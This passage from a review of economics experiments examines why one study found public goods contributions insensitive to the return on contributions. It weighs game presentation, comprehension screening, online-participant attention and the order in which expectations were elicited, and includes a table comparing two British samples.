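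Signalling may explain part of the response in repeated games. It can't explain why people gave more in the transfer game and cooperated more in the one-time prisoner's dilemmas when the ratio was higher, because nobody could influence a partner in those games either.

### The form of the game

Struwe and colleagues cite studies in which people behaved differently in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, and conclude that results from one don't necessarily apply to the other. The way a game presents its payoffs may matter. Charness and colleagues drew the payoff table on a board and discussed every outcome aloud, so participants could see at once what two cooperators would earn. People in a public goods game see a rate of return and have to work out what each of them would earn if everyone contributed fully.

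In a prisoner's dilemma, people must also choose between cooperating fully and not at all. Someone who would like to give half may give nothing at a low return and everything at a high one. In a public goods game, the same person can give half at both returns.

Neither feature can be the whole explanation. Players in the transfer game could give any amount and still responded, and so did Gächter and Marino Fages' participants in an ordinary public goods game. Gächter and Marino Fages discuss an earlier version of Struwe and colleagues' results. They note that both experiments used Prolific and attribute the conflict to "procedural differences" without saying which ones. The experiments differed in group size, in the schedule and in the participants' ages; Gächter and Marino Fages recruited only people aged 18 to 25.

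### Comprehension and attention

Capraro and colleagues excluded people who got any question about the payoffs wrong. Struwe and colleagues let participants try again until they answered correctly, so a larger number of confused people may have remained. If those people ignored the return, they would have made the average response smaller.

However, the dilution would have to be extreme. If attentive participants raised their contributions by 24 points, as the transfer game implies, the average rise would fall to 5 points only if about 80 per cent of participants ignored the return. The distributions of contributions don't look like random choice. Only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results.

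The difference in screening may also have been smaller than it seems. In the main British sample, 232 people completed the experiment, 87 gave up before finishing the comprehension questions and nine ran out of time. The share who dropped out was therefore close to the share Capraro and colleagues excluded, although some may have left for reasons unrelated to the questions. Gächter and Marino Fages also let people retry their comprehension questions, and found a response.

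Another possible explanation is that people on Prolific pay too little attention to payoffs, but this would not explain why the Austrian students in the laboratory did not respond to the return either. Struwe and colleagues point out that in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Prolific participants hardly responded to the incentives in prisoner's dilemmas, while laboratory participants did. However, Gächter and Marino Fages' participants on Prolific did respond to the return.

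### Beliefs that did not move

Struwe and colleagues' main explanation is that people contribute as much as they expect others to, and that these expectations did not change with the return. This fits the data and explains why conditional cooperators had no reason to give more. It doesn't explain why expectations stayed the same, or why people who care about total earnings did not give more, since they had reason to do so whatever they expected from others.

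Asking participants about their expectations first may have affected those expectations. The table compares the two British samples, with all figures as percentages of the endowment.

| | Estimate first: contributed | Estimate first: expected | Contribution first: contributed | Contribution first: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.4 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 30.2 |
| m = 0.8 | 41.6 | 41.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
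| m = 0.8, half the endowment | 42.3 | 39.7 | 44.1 | 43.7 |

When people contributed first, their expectations were 5.5 points higher at the higher return with the same endowment, and 13.4 points higher with half the endowment. When they estimated first, their expectations were slightly lower at the higher return in both cases. For half the endowment, the two orders differ by about 16 points, roughly three times the standard error. Contributions followed a similar pattern, but the difference between the orders is 9 points and could easily be due to chance.

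People who have to guess what others will do before thinking about their own choice may guess a little below half, whatever the return, and then contribute a similar amount. Charness and colleagues asked for guesses only after people had chosen, and Capraro and colleagues did not measure expectations, so guessing first could not have suppressed a response to the return in either experiment.

Struwe and colleagues conclude that the order had no systematic effect, and the evidence that it did is limited. They collected the two British samples seven months apart instead of randomly assigning people to an order, so other differences between the samples may partly explain the results. People who contributed first may have based their estimates on what they had just given. Even in that sample, contributions with the same endowment rose by only 4.7 points. The interval, from about −4 to 14, is compatible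 with both no response and the rise of about 10 points that Gächter and Marino Fages found.
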